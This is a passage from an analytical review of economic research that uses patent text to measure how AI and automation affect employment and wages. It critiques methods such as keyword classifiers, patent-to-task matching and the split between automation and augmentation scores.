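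The effect was small nationally. The AI adoption explained by establishments' tasks is estimated to have reduced other hiring by about 1 percent in finance and 0.92 percent in manufacturing. Comparisons of whole occupations showed no detectable effect on employment or wages, and comparisons of industries showed no detectable effect on employment.

Measuring AI adoption instead of exposure would have reversed the sign of the result. Establishments that posted more AI vacancies also posted more vacancies of other kinds, probably because growing businesses hire more of every kind of worker. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore measured exposure from the tasks that establishments already had in 2010, which later growth could not have influenced.

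Their results also bear on Webb's assumption about slopes. They included his software score as a control and found that it had no consistent relationship with hiring between 2010 and 2018. In some regressions that also included his AI score, higher software scores were associated with more hiring. They measured vacancies at establishments rather than employment in occupations, so this does not contradict the negative slope for 1980 to 2010. But it suggests that the effect of software may have changed between the two periods, which makes it harder to justify using the old slope for AI.

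### Britain and Germany

Lábaj and colleagues built new exposure scores for the United Kingdom by comparing robot and AI patents with British occupation descriptions. Between 2010 and 2020, higher exposure to either technology was associated with a lower wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Robots reduced demand for low-skilled workers, while AI moved demand away from high-skilled workers. The evidence for this shift away from high-skilled workers was weak when they estimated the effects of both technologies together.

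They assumed from the start that these technologies lower demand for labour. This assumption does not make the regression slope negative, but it does affect how they describe a negative slope. A larger concern is that exposure to AI in Britain rises steadily with income and is highest among graduates. Lábaj and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that the share of British people with a degree tripled between 1993 and 2016, and that the extra pay graduates earn has fallen since 1997 everywhere except London. Anything else that held back graduates' pay in this decade could therefore look like an effect of AI. The British task descriptions are also less detailed than those in O*NET, which makes the scores less precise.

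In Germany, the result for wages was the opposite. Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024), in *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, applied Webb's scores to the employment records of about 3 million German workers. Between 2012 and 2019, wage growth was 2.3 percentage points higher for workers whose occupations were one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Controlling for worker and firm characteristics and broad occupational groups changed this very little.

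Özgul and colleagues interpret faster wage growth as support for augmentation. They also considered whether AI had instead pushed out the least productive workers first, leaving those whose pay was growing anyway. If so, people in exposed jobs should have been more likely to become unemployed, leave the workforce or move into marginal jobs. They were, but by less than 0.01 percentage points with full controls, which is far too small to explain the wage result.

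That does not show that AI augmented workers. Replacing some workers can also raise demand for those who remain if the cost savings are large, as in the American model. Özgul and colleagues also did not observe whether a worker's employer used AI. They assumed that exposed occupations used more of it, citing studies of job advertisements. AI exposure in Germany is highest in IT and manufacturing occupations, and employers may have raised pay in these jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

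The German and American results can both be right. The German study follows people who already had jobs in 2012, while Acemoglu and colleagues counted job advertisements. An employer can recruit less while paying existing staff more. That would be the opposite of what Kogan and colleagues found for labour-augmenting technology in the United States, where employers hired more people and existing workers lost out.

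The German result challenges Webb's inequality projection more directly, because it uses his own AI score and finds a positive relationship with wages. Seven years of data from Germany cannot rule out a negative relationship over 30 years in another country. The result also doesn't show that AI increased inequality in Germany, since Özgul and colleagues found no link between exposure and wage growth in jobs requiring the lowest or highest level of skill. But it does mean that a negative relationship shouldn't be taken for granted.

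Results for whole regions are also more positive than those for occupations in Britain. Lábaj and colleagues describe a study by Prytkova and co-authors that matched about 200,000 patents on new digital technologies to European occupations and industries. Between 2012 and 2019, exposure to these technologies generally raised the share of a region's population in work. A regional comparison can include jobs that a technology creates in other occupations nearby. In a comparison between occupations, those new jobs would make the exposed occupations look worse. The study covered 40 groups of digital technologies, so the result is not specifically about AI.

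In the November 2025 revision of their patent-based study, Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology lowers the earnings of both blue-collar and white-collar workers. But they separated labour-saving from labour-augmenting technology before running their regressions, so the result does not show whether a higher score on a measure that combines the two goes with gains or losses for workers.

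### Would labour shortages limit the harm?

Septiandri and colleagues argued that labour shortages would limit AI's effect, based on a correlation of 0.58 between sectors' AI Impact scores and their vacancy rates. That figure excluded some sectors, and with all of them included the correlation was only 0.28. The p-value was 0.29, which means that a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time if the scores and vacancy rates were unrelated.

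The difference comes entirely from removing accommodation and food services. The p-values imply that there were only about 16 sectors, so a single one can have a large influence. Septiandri and colleagues removed this sector because it was more than two standard deviations from their fitted line. Removing the point furthest from a line will nearly always make the remaining points fit better, so the removal needs some other justification, such as an error in the data. The sector had a low AI Impact score and an unusually high vacancy rate for that score. It is a real example of a labour shortage where AI patents offer little help, which is the opposite of the pattern that would support the argument.

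The sector scores are also rough. Septiandri and colleagues assigned an occupation to a sector only if more than half of its workers were employed there, so an occupation spread over many sectors would not count toward any sector's score. Within each sector, they gave every occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people worked in it.

Even a strong correlation between sectors would be little evidence of what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated reports, have the 20th-highest AI Impact score. They work in health care, one of the sectors that Septiandri and colleagues describe as short of workers. A hospital that cannot find enough nurses can still need fewer transcriptionists, and a transcriptionist who is laid off cannot fill a nursing vacancy without years of training.

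## Can a patent's own wording show that it saves labour?

A patent's wording can show that a machine works without an operator, or that its inventors hoped to save labour, but not that workers will lose their jobs. Webb matched patents to tasks without separating inventions that replace workers from those that help them, as did Septiandri and colleagues. Other economists have tried to pick out patents meant to replace labour by training a program on hand-labelled patents, counting automation words across whole classes of machinery, and searching for sentences about saving labour.

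### Teaching a program to recognise automation

Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, defined an automation patent as one for a machine or computer program that carries out a process by itself, so that people only start and supervise it. This definition covers self-checkout kiosks and ATMs, but also a gaming machine and an information terminal for funeral homes, which may not replace anyone. They kept it broad because they did not want to assume what automation does to employment before measuring it.

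They labelled 560 randomly chosen US patents by hand as automation patents or not, and a second person reviewed every label. They then cut words down to their stems, so "automated" and "automatically" both became "automat", and kept the 623 stems that best separated the two groups. A Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each stem as separate evidence, used them to label 5 million patents granted between 1976 and 2014. If "automat" appeared in 60 percent of automation patents and 10 percent of others, for example, finding it would multiply the odds that a patent is about automation by six.

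On a separate test sample of 199 patents, the program agreed with the human label 77 percent of the time. It missed 22 percent of the automation patents and wrongly flagged 23 percent of the rest. Only about a quarter of the training patents were automation patents. At these error rates, among 1,000 patents with that mix, the program would correctly flag 195 and wrongly flag about 173, so only 53 percent of the flagged patents would be automation patents.

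The errors also make it hard to say how common automation patents are. By the program's count, their share rose from 23 percent in 1976 to 59 percent in 2014. A standard correction for both kinds of error is:

true share = (flagged share − 0.23) ÷ (0.78 − 0.23)

This gives 0 percent for 1976 and 65 percent for 2014. Inventors were patenting automatic machines in 1976, so the test sample's error rates can't be right for that year, and the 1976 figure means very little. The increase is more believable, because constant error rates could not have produced it.

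Mann and Püttmann argue that the program's mistakes, if unbiased, only add noise, which makes an effect on employment harder to detect. But if the program wrongly flagged more patents in industries that were growing anyway, automation would look better for jobs than it is.

### Labelling classes of machine

In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) were sceptical of labelling patents by hand, because patents are technical descriptions that don't always discuss an invention's goal. They looked for machinery that lets equipment replace workers in some tasks, which is closer to what exposure researchers want to know. They used the codes that patent offices assign to judge detailed classes of machinery rather than individual patents.

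They searched 267,997 English-language European patent applications for keywords such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", and calculated a share for each class:

s(t) = applications in class t with at least one keyword ÷ all applications in class t

Hémous and colleagues counted some keywords only under extra conditions. Words beginning with "automat" had to appear at least five times, or at least twice in the same sentence as a word such as "machine" or "warehouse", because phrases like "automatic transmission" have nothing to do with replacing workers. Their stricter list of automation classes includes those where more than 48 percent of applications had a keyword, and their looser list lowers the threshold to 40 percent. Every patent in a listed class counts as automation, even if it contains no keywords itself.

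Hémous and colleagues label whole classes of patents because two inventors can describe the same machine with or without automation keywords. The wording of one patent is therefore weak evidence, while the combined wording of a hundred or more is much stronger. They acknowledge that exceptions within a class get the wrong label, and they read sample patents from each category to check that the results were reasonable. But in a class just above the stricter cut-off, about half the applications have no keyword, and some of those will not be about automation.

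The two methods give very different results. Of the machinery patents both studies covered, 9.4 percent are on the stricter list, while Mann and Püttmann's program flagged 29.8 percent. The program flagged 70 percent of the patents on the stricter list, but only about 22 percent of those it flagged are on that list. Many patents for lifts and printing machines meet Mann and Püttmann's definition because the machines run by themselves, but Hémous and colleagues left them off their list.

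Their best evidence for the labels comes from how inventors respond to wages. When low-skilled wages in the countries where a machinery maker sells its products rose by 1 percent, the company applied for 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. Wages had no such effect on its other machinery patents. Germany's Hartz reforms, which made low-skilled labour cheaper from 2003, had the opposite effect. Between 2005 and 2010, a foreign company with a tenth of its market exposure in Germany had a 27 percent smaller increase in automation patents than one with none. If the labels were mostly wrong, wages should have affected automation patents and other machinery patents in much the same way.

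American industries with a higher share of automation patents among their machinery patents lost more routine work between 1980 and 1998. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a fall of about 1.4 centiles per decade in routine cognitive work and 1.3 in routine manual work. Employment fell within manufacturing, but Hémous and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on employment across the whole economy.

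This method would be hard to extend to AI. It relies on keywords drawn from well-known automation technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, which is why Hémous and colleagues limited it to machinery.

### Searching for a stated purpose

Both methods can flag a patent whose inventors never mentioned workers. Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2020), in *Robots and the Origin of Their Labour-Saving Impact*, required an explicit statement about labour. From 3.6 million US patent applications filed between 2009 and 2018, they took 29,789 that had a robot classification code or used the word "robot" at least ten times. A lower threshold would have let in patents such as those for golf balls that a robot merely launches during testing. They then looked for sentences containing a word from each of these lists, in any grammatical form:

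| Action | Object | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| reduce, replace, eliminate, save, lower, substitute, automate | labour, worker, human, employee, manpower, job | cost, expenditure, expense, hour, intensity, task, time, skill |

The search flagged 1,666 patents. A sentence can contain the right words without being about saving labour, so Montobbio and colleagues checked all of the patents by hand and kept 1,276, or 77 percent. That percentage doesn't account for labour-saving patents that the search missed, and there are probably many. The 1,276 are only 4.3 percent of the robot patents, and it is hard to believe that so few robot patents are for something that saves labour. Inventors may often think the saving is too obvious to mention, so a patent can't be counted as augmenting just because it doesn't mention saving labour.

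Boeing held the most labour-saving patents, with 45, and Amazon and UPS were also among the leading holders. A patent's stated aim of saving labour is probably better evidence when it comes from a company that could use the robots in its own warehouses than from a manufacturer looking for customers.

### From robot patents to occupations

Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2023), in *Labour-saving automation*, then linked the 1,276 patents to occupations. They measured how similar O*NET's task descriptions are to the official definitions of 671 technology classes, based on shared words. For example, the definition of the coffee and tea class has a similarity of 0.81 with the task of preparing and serving drinks such as coffee and tea. They weighted each class by how often it appears among the labour-saving patents, added up the results for each task, and combined the tasks into a score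 for each occupation.

Drivers of forklifts and other industrial trucks were the most exposed, followed by machinery maintenance workers, people who feed machines, and hand packers. The most exposed tenth of occupations employed about 12.6 million Americans, or 8.6 percent of workers. Between 1999 and 2019, employment growth was about 100 percentage points lower at the top of the exposure scale than at the bottom, and wage growth was about 15 points lower. These growth differences come from simple regressions on exposure alone, so they also include the effects of trade and anything else that hurt the same occupations. Half of the period also predates the earliest of the patents.

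Some matches look accidental. One of the 15 most exposed tasks is providing information about community health and social resources, which is an unlikely task for robots. Another is coordinating "transmission loads" on power lines, which may score high because robots load and unload things.

A larger problem is that the statement about saving labour plays no part in the comparison with tasks. A technology class that is common in robot patents generally will also be common in the labour-saving ones, so it will get a large weight even if its patents are no more likely than others to mention saving labour. When Montobbio and colleagues compared tasks with the full text of the patents instead of the class definitions, the top occupations included robotics engineers and technicians, who develop and install the robots. They took this as support for using class definitions, which pointed to the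 workers whom robots might replace. But it also means that a researcher can start with the same labour-saving patents and identify either the likely losers or the likely winners, depending on which text they match with tasks.

### Asking a language model

A language model can classify a patent by purpose from its full text, without a fixed list of words. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, used language models to sort American AI patents from 2007 to 2023 into seven areas by function. They then used records of workers' skills and job changes to see what happened to employees. They found that AI for engagement, learning or creativity augmented workers, while AI for perception displaced them. The evidence about replacement came from the employment records, after the models had identified what the inventions do.

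Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, classified the 24,758 AI patents behind the AI Impact score by whether they emphasised automation or human involvement, and concluded that automation dominates. They based this conclusion largely on the matched tasks, which tended to be done alone and were often predictable. In health care, they treated automated analysis of blood vessels as automation and therapy planning for individual patients as augmentation. A cardiologist could use either as an aid, so this distinction depends on an assumption about how hospitals will use the software.

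Research on a related question shows how to check a language model's labels. Pelaez and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale text analysis using generative language models*, used GPT-4 to look for statements of public value in the sentences of 154,934 AI patent documents. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling for Classifying and Mapping Patent Innovation* (2026) reports that agreement with GPT-4's labels reached up to 95 percent on a separate set of 1,000 sentences. It also warns that one model can be consistently wrong and that different models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between models cannot replace labels from people.

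Even a model that agreed perfectly with people would only label patents as well as they do. If a careful reader can't tell from the PET application whether a hospital will keep its neurologists, a model's copy of that reader's label won't show it either.

### What a stated purpose is worth

Inventors do not have to mention labour to get a patent, so whether they do may depend on their customers. A company selling to warehouses has a reason to emphasise savings on wages, while a company selling very similar technology to hospitals may prefer to describe it as help for doctors.

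Mann and Püttmann point out that patent applicants have an incentive to provide exact information so that they get full protection. This is a good reason to trust a patent's description of how the invention works, but not a forecast of wage savings, because the protection does not depend on one. Montobbio and colleagues checked whether their labour-saving patents reflected the writing style of a few patent attorneys. More than 450 attorneys or firms had handled the patents, and the busiest had handled only 37. One firm's stock phrases are therefore unlikely to explain the labour-saving wording, but a habit shared across the profession could. One of the sentences that Montobbio and colleagues quote as labour-saving is only a background remark that many industries use automated systems to cut labour costs or raise productivity.

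A patent that sincerely claims to save labour can still describe augmentation. The phrase "saves workers time" passes the search, and it is true of software that halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan, even though the radiologist still reads every one. Montobbio and colleagues accept that the effect on labour depends on the companies that adopt a technology, and say they are studying what inventors were trying to do. Inventors' intentions are reasonable to study, but an exposure score based on them leaves it uncertain how companies will use the technology.

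### When the label is right and employment grows

Automation can also raise employment through the productivity effect, and the new jobs may be in a different industry from the one using the machines. To look for this, Mann and Püttmann estimated which industries could use each patent, based on records in which Canadian patent officers had noted likely users. They used these estimates to calculate how much new automation was available to employers in about 700 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work.

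A one-unit increase in the automation index raised employment within five years by 0.36 percent of the population aged 16 and over, about a quarter of the average five-year increase. The gain came entirely from services and other work outside manufacturing, where the estimate was 0.35. The estimate for manufacturing was −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In an earlier draft, Mann and Püttmann (2017) reported that manufacturing employment fell and that growth in service jobs more than made up for it. Septiandri and colleagues repeat the claim about manufacturing losses. The published results show more limited losses, in some industries, especially machinery and computer manufacturing, and in areas with a lot of routine factory work. Manufacturing as a whole lost jobs to automation only from the 2000s on.

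Growing companies may also patent more, which would make automation look good for employment. Mann and Püttmann therefore based their estimates on patents held by foreigners, universities and governments, assuming that foreign inventors respond mainly to conditions at home. Hémous and colleagues' German results cast doubt on this assumption, because foreign companies that sold machines in Germany responded to labour costs there. Foreign inventors could respond to American labour costs in the same way. This objection is weaker for government patents.

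Patents without the automation label were associated with lower employment, by 0.28 percent of the population per unit, which is puzzling if the label is supposed to identify harm to workers. Mann and Püttmann suggest the reason is that many of these are chemical and drug patents, which companies often hold to block competitors. Automation patents raised total employment significantly only until the mid-1990s, perhaps because later machines could do more of the tasks that had been left to people, or added less to productivity.

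## Does it help to match patents to what a job produces?

Matching patents to what a job produces helps with averages over many patents and years, but much less with a single patent or occupation. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared patents with two descriptions of each occupation: the tasks its workers do and the things they produce. It counted a patent that resembles the tasks as automation and one that resembles the products as augmentation. Between 1940 and 2018, American employment grew faster in occupations with more augmentation patents and more slowly in those with more automation patents. The text matching did not use employment data, so this is good evidence that patents can help separate the two effects. Less evidence supports later attempts to apply the idea to AI.

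### Tasks go in, products come out

A task description lists the work a person does in a job. A machine that does one of those tasks may leave the worker with less to do. An invention that improves what the job produces, or makes a new version possible, gives customers a reason to buy more and may require workers with new expertise.

For example, a 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus" matches the tasks of mail handlers, so Autor and colleagues count it as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matches an occupation that includes fingernail technicians. It gives the technicians another treatment to sell, so it counts as augmentation. The automation patents also include a 1979 "Wash-and-wear coat", which matches the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat could reduce the need for these workers even though it doesn't perform their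 tasks.

Autor and colleagues used the Census Bureau's index of occupations to describe what occupations produce. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and the bureau's coders look up each description in the index, which lists roughly 30,000 detailed job titles, or micro-titles. If coders keep finding a description that fits none of them, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The bureau added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

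People did all three jobs before the titles entered the index, so a new title shows when a specialty became common, not when it began. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next one, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. Autor and colleagues found new titles by comparing successive editions of the index, and excluded rewordings of existing titles. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" because the index already had "Software developer".

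They estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many workers hold each title, so they assume that if 30 percent of an occupation's titles are new, 30 percent of its workers hold them. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a follow-up by the same four economists and gives a much lower figure: 18 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. Starting the count 30 years later explains some of the difference, but the 60 percent is still a rough estimate.

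### One procedure, two scores

Autor and colleagues used the full text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018. They took tasks from the 1939 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles for the years up to 1980, and from the 1977 edition for later years. They removed job titles from the task descriptions so that the tasks would not also describe products.

From each text they kept the nouns and verbs, replaced each word with its embedding, and averaged the embeddings. Words that are frequent in one document but rare in others got more weight. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every patent and every occupation, and kept the most similar 15 percent of pairs in each decade. They did this once with tasks and once with micro-titles. An occupation's two scores are:

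automation exposure(j, t) = ln Σ c(p), over patents p from period t that match the tasks of occupation j

augmentation exposure(j, t) = ln Σ c(p), over patents p from period t that match the micro-titles of occupation j

Here c(p) is how often other patents cite patent p, relative to patents of about the same age, so influential inventions count for more. The two scores differ only in the text that describes the occupation.

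One patent can count towards both scores or neither, and it can augment one occupation while automating another. For example, "Methods and apparatus for storing confidential information" matches the titles of computer scientists and the tasks of billing clerks. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had objected that automating one person's work can augment someone else's. Unlike a single label on each patent, this method can represent that.

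The two scores tend to rise together across occupations, with a correlation of 0.63 between 1940 and 1980 and 0.74 between 1980 and 2018. Autor and colleagues expected this, because many inventions both automate and augment work, and because growing demand for an occupation's product attracts inventors of every kind. They acknowledge that their procedure may not separate the two cleanly. A title such as "Automatic welding machine operator" describes a task as well as a product, so some patents with similar wording will be for machines that weld.

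### Where new job titles appear

If augmentation patents create demand for new expertise, new titles should appear where there are more of them. Autor and colleagues tested this with a regression for each occupation and decade:

ln(expected new titles) = β₁ × augmentation exposure + β₂ × automation exposure + controls

Both scores are logarithms, so β₁ is roughly the percentage change in new titles that goes with 1 percent more augmentation exposure. Among occupations in the same broad group, 10 percent more augmentation exposure went with about 2.1 percent more new titles per decade. For automation exposure, the figure was 0.2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Automation exposure did predict new titles when it was the only score in the regression, but the relationship almost disappeared when augmentation exposure was added.

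The new titles and the text used to find augmentation patents come from the same index, so the test could be circular. Once "Technician, wind turbine" is in the index, for example, patents on wind turbines will match it. Autor and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the index from the start of each 40-year period, and again after deleting each decade's new titles before matching. The results were similar, so circularity does not explain the finding.

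New titles also have causes that patents don't show, so an occupation with a low augmentation score can still develop new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues found that competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in occupations exposed to it, while changes in the age of the population sped it up in others. Waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses gained new specialties this way, although few augmentation patents are aimed at such jobs.

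### What happened to employment

A simple comparison of patents and employment can mislead because demand affects both. If people start buying more of something, employers hire more workers to make it and inventors patent more ways to improve it, so the patents can look like the cause of the hiring. Autor and colleagues needed a source of patents that current demand could not have produced, so they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier.

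A breakthrough patent is unlike the patents of the previous five years but similar to those of the next ten. Autor and colleagues counted a patent as a breakthrough if its ratio of later to earlier similarity was in the top tenth for its decade. Technology classes with more breakthroughs had more patents of all kinds 20 years later, but had not had unusually many in the decade before. The researchers then checked whether each occupation matched more of these early breakthroughs than the median, controlling for how many patents of any kind it had matched at the time. They used the result to predict the occupation's later exposure, and estimated the effect on employment from only that predicted part.

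By this method, 10 percent more augmentation exposure raised employment by 0.36 percent over a decade, and 10 percent more automation exposure lowered it by 0.42 percent. These estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they miss new jobs in other industries. They are therefore compatible with Mann and Püttmann's finding that automation raised employment in whole areas.

Doubling augmentation exposure raises employment by about 2.5 percent over a decade, and doubling automation exposure lowers it by about 2.9 percent. The effects nearly cancel out, so doubling both lowers employment by only 0.4 percent. Neither effect would be visible in a single score that combined the two.

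The method assumes that old breakthroughs affect employment only through the patents that follow them, which may not be quite true. The microprocessor, for example, could keep changing office work for decades even without further patents. But the old technology would probably affect workers in the same direction as its successors, so I expect this to distort the size of the estimates more than their signs.

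Augmentation also raises pay. After adjusting for changes in who holds the jobs, Autor and colleagues found that 10 percent more augmentation exposure raised wages by about 0.08 percent. Individual records from 1940 show that people with new job titles earned 6 percent more than similar people with older titles in the same occupation. In the follow-up, Salomons and the same co-authors report that this premium shrinks as the new expertise spreads.

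These averages allow for many exceptions. Between 1980 and 2018, machinists and radiologic technologists both had high automation exposure relative to their augmentation exposure, so the theory predicts that both occupations would tend to shrink. The machinist occupation did shrink, but the San Francisco Bay Area now has a shortage of radiologic technologists, who run medical scanners.

### The change after 1980

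Augmentation seems to have become weaker after 1980, and automation more harmful. The table shows the estimated ten-year effect of 10 percent more exposure, comparing occupations within the same broad group.

| Outcome and type of exposure | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| New titles, augmentation | +2.6% | +1.4% |
| Employment, augmentation, simple comparison | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Employment, automation, simple comparison | −0.03% | −0.20% |
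| Employment, augmentation, using breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Employment, automation, using breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

The differences in every row run in the same direction, but some are less certain than others. The estimates that use breakthroughs are imprecise for the earlier period, and chance could account for the differences between their two columns. The simple comparisons are precise enough to make chance a less likely explanation, but they are the ones that shifts in demand could distort. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to settle whether automation has accelerated. Even so, a forecast for AI based on all eight decades would be more optimistic than one based on the last four.

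### Using micro-titles to score AI

Septiandri and colleagues adapted the idea for AI patents. They built an augmentation score in the same way as their AI Impact score, but from micro-titles instead of tasks:

augmentation(j) = number of micro-titles in occupation j with a close enough AI patent ÷ number of micro-titles in occupation j

Septiandri and colleagues borrowed the two texts from Autor and colleagues but not the rest of the method. Autor and colleagues added up all the patents that matched an occupation in a decade, usually dozens and sometimes hundreds or thousands, so no single match had much influence. Septiandri and colleagues used only the nearest patent to each title, so one accidental match can change an occupation's score. They also did not test whether their augmentation score predicts new titles or employment. The evidence that micro-titles capture augmentation therefore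 comes from technologies of all kinds up to 2018, and may not hold for a different calculation with AI patents from 2015 to 2022.

In one of their own examples, a patent for forecasting solar power matches both the micro-title "solar thermal installer" and the task of simulating how much energy a solar power system will produce. The first match counts towards augmentation and the second towards automation, so a single match can reveal little about which effect the patent has.

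The task match makes sense, because forecasting software could take over some of the simulation work or help the person who does it. The title match is harder to defend and may come mostly from the word "solar". Better forecasts could make solar electricity more useful to power companies, which would then order more panels and create work for installers. But solar thermal systems collect heat, often for hot water, and the people who install them have little to gain from a forecast of electricity output.

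Another patent, on providing data for digital maps, matches both the title "digital cartographer" and the task of mapping forest land with digital systems. The patent does concern what cartographers produce, but the title match still doesn't show augmentation, because a machine that replaced cartographers would also produce maps. A patent that resembles what a job produces could describe either a better product for the worker to make or a way to make it without the worker.

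### Is a missing match a sign of augmentation?

Septiandri and colleagues divide occupations into four groups by whether they are high or low on automation and on augmentation. They describe occupations with low automation and high augmentation as augmented by AI rather than replaced. One of their examples is hearing aid specialists, whose tasks include counselling patients and families about hearing loss. No patent matched this task, which they attribute to the empathy it requires. They make a similar argument about electronics repairers, who consult customers and engineers about the layout of equipment.

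A missing match is weak evidence that AI can't do a task. A task counts as unmatched when its nearest patent falls below a cut-off, which is set so that 90 percent of all tasks miss it. Inventors may also have described the same activity in other words, or not have patented it by 2022. Counselling, for example, is mostly conversation, and the patents largely predate the language models that now hold conversations with more than a billion people.

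Even if AI couldn't counsel patients, this would not mean that it augments the people who do. Pile-driver operators have hardly any tasks that match AI patents, which suggests that AI patents have little to do with their work. Augmentation requires a technology that makes the worker more productive or the product more valuable. Evidence that AI augments hearing aid specialists would have to come from the patents that match their micro-titles, but Septiandri and colleagues discuss only the task without a match.

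An unmatched task can matter in combination with matched ones. If software tested and adjusted hearing aids, specialists might have more time for counselling and see more patients, just as translators could benefit when software drafts their texts. But that benefit would come from the tasks AI had taken over, and whether specialists gained overall would depend on how many more people bought hearing aids.

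### What a split at the median can show

Septiandri and colleagues divided occupations into four groups at the median automation and augmentation scores, so about half the occupations count as high on automation and about half as high on augmentation. These proportions would be the same even if AI could do almost nothing, or almost everything. Two almost identical occupations can also get different labels if one is just above a median and the other just below it.

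The split is least useful when the two scores rise together. If they follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, the share of occupations that are high on both or low on both is:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

If the two measures were uncorrelated, 50 percent of occupations would be high on both or low on both, and each of the four groups would contain a quarter of occupations. With the correlation of 0.74 that Autor and colleagues found for 1980 to 2018, that share rises to about 76 percent. Only about 12 percent of occupations would then count as augmented and 12 percent as automated. For occupations high on both measures, the question of whether workers are replaced or augmented would remain open.

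Autor and colleagues' regressions can handle an occupation that is high on both kinds of exposure, because they use employment data to estimate how much each kind matters. A chart with four quarters has no such weights. It also can't support the claim that AI augments neurologists and air traffic controllers instead of replacing them, because both are among the ten occupations with the highest task scores and so could at best be high on both kinds of exposure.

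Another problem is that, according to the preprint, Septiandri and colleagues averaged the similarities over broad occupational groups, defined by the first two digits of the official classification, and took the medians of those averages. Hearing aid specialists share their first two digits with neurologists, radiologists and cardiovascular technologists, who have the highest AI Impact score of all. We can learn very little about hearing aid specialists from an average over this whole group.

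### Using the mean and spread of task scores

Septiandri and colleagues also tried a method that Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond developed for the International Labour Organization in a 2023 study of generative AI. The method uses only the task scores. An occupation's mean score shows how exposed its tasks are overall, and the standard deviation shows how much their exposure varies. The table applies the method to three made-up occupations with five tasks each.

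| Task scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | Automated |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Augmented |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.32 | The "big unknown" |

An occupation with a low mean and a low standard deviation counts as unaffected. The reasoning is that if AI can do nearly all of a job's tasks, employers may not need the worker, but if it can do only one, the worker stays and has more time for the others. The argument about hearing aid specialists fits this reasoning better than it fits the comparison of tasks and products, because it depends on a task that AI does not do.

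Hampole and colleagues' results give the idea some support. They found that occupations gained employment when their AI exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. But they also found that higher average exposure reduced employment, so the net effect depends on the size of both. The method also assumes that the remaining tasks are enough to keep the worker employed. If the one exposed task in the second row takes up 80 percent of the working week, the employer may need far fewer people, and an unweighted mean would not show this.

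Applying the method to patents adds another difficulty, because the similarity of two texts does not measure how well AI can do a task. The closest matches for the 20 highest-scoring occupations all have similarities between 0.82 and 0.88. With differences this small, the wording of task descriptions could strongly affect the standard deviation. "The big unknown" is a sensible label for jobs in which AI could do most but not all of the work, which are also the jobs people would most like an answer about.

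### Testing augmentation by AI against employment

Marguerit (2025), in *Augmenting or Automating Labor?*, goes further than Septiandri and colleagues by relating AI exposure to new job titles, employment and wages in the United States between 2015 and 2022. Marguerit measured exposure to automation AI, which substitutes for labour, separately from exposure to augmentation AI, which enhances what workers produce. Automation AI reduced all three outcomes in low-skilled occupations, while augmentation AI led to new kinds of work and higher wages in high-skilled occupations.

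This suggests that AI may widen the gap between high and low wages, whereas Webb projected that AI would narrow it. Webb's projection fails if well-paid workers are exposed mainly to AI that augments them, because their high exposure scores then indicate gains instead of losses. Marguerit also finds that automation AI held back new kinds of work in low-skilled jobs, while Autor and colleagues found no clear effect of automation on new job titles over the longer period.

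To separate the effects of AI from those of American demand, Marguerit used AI development in countries with limited economic ties to the United States. This is a better safeguard than using foreign patents in general, since inventors who sell little to Americans have little reason to respond to American wages. It protects less well against events that affect many countries at once, such as the pandemic, which fell within the study period. The pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and shops around the world and hit many low-skilled jobs especially hard. Seven years is also a short time for new specialties to appear. The Census Bureau, for example, added "Airplane designer" to its index four decades after the Wright brothers had called themselves inventors of aeroplanes.

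## What do patents leave out, and do other measures do better?

Patents cover some kinds of AI much better than others, and they are a poor guide to the language models many people now use at work. Researchers have filled part of this gap with scores built from ratings of tasks and from records of chatbot use. These scores often disagree, and they still leave unclear whether AI replaces workers or augments them.

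### Gaps and delays in the patent record

A patent makes an invention public, so a company that wants to keep its method secret has a reason not to apply for one. Researchers can also publish a method without seeking a patent, and then nobody else can patent it because it is no longer new. Patent data miss both kinds of invention. They also include inventions that nobody has ever used.

These gaps are uneven because some uses of AI are much easier to patent than others. A robot that welds car doors is a new machine that its builder can describe, but someone who discovers that a chatbot can draft a good tenancy agreement has only found a new use for an existing product. This unevenness makes the gaps matter more for Webb's scores, which depend only on shares.

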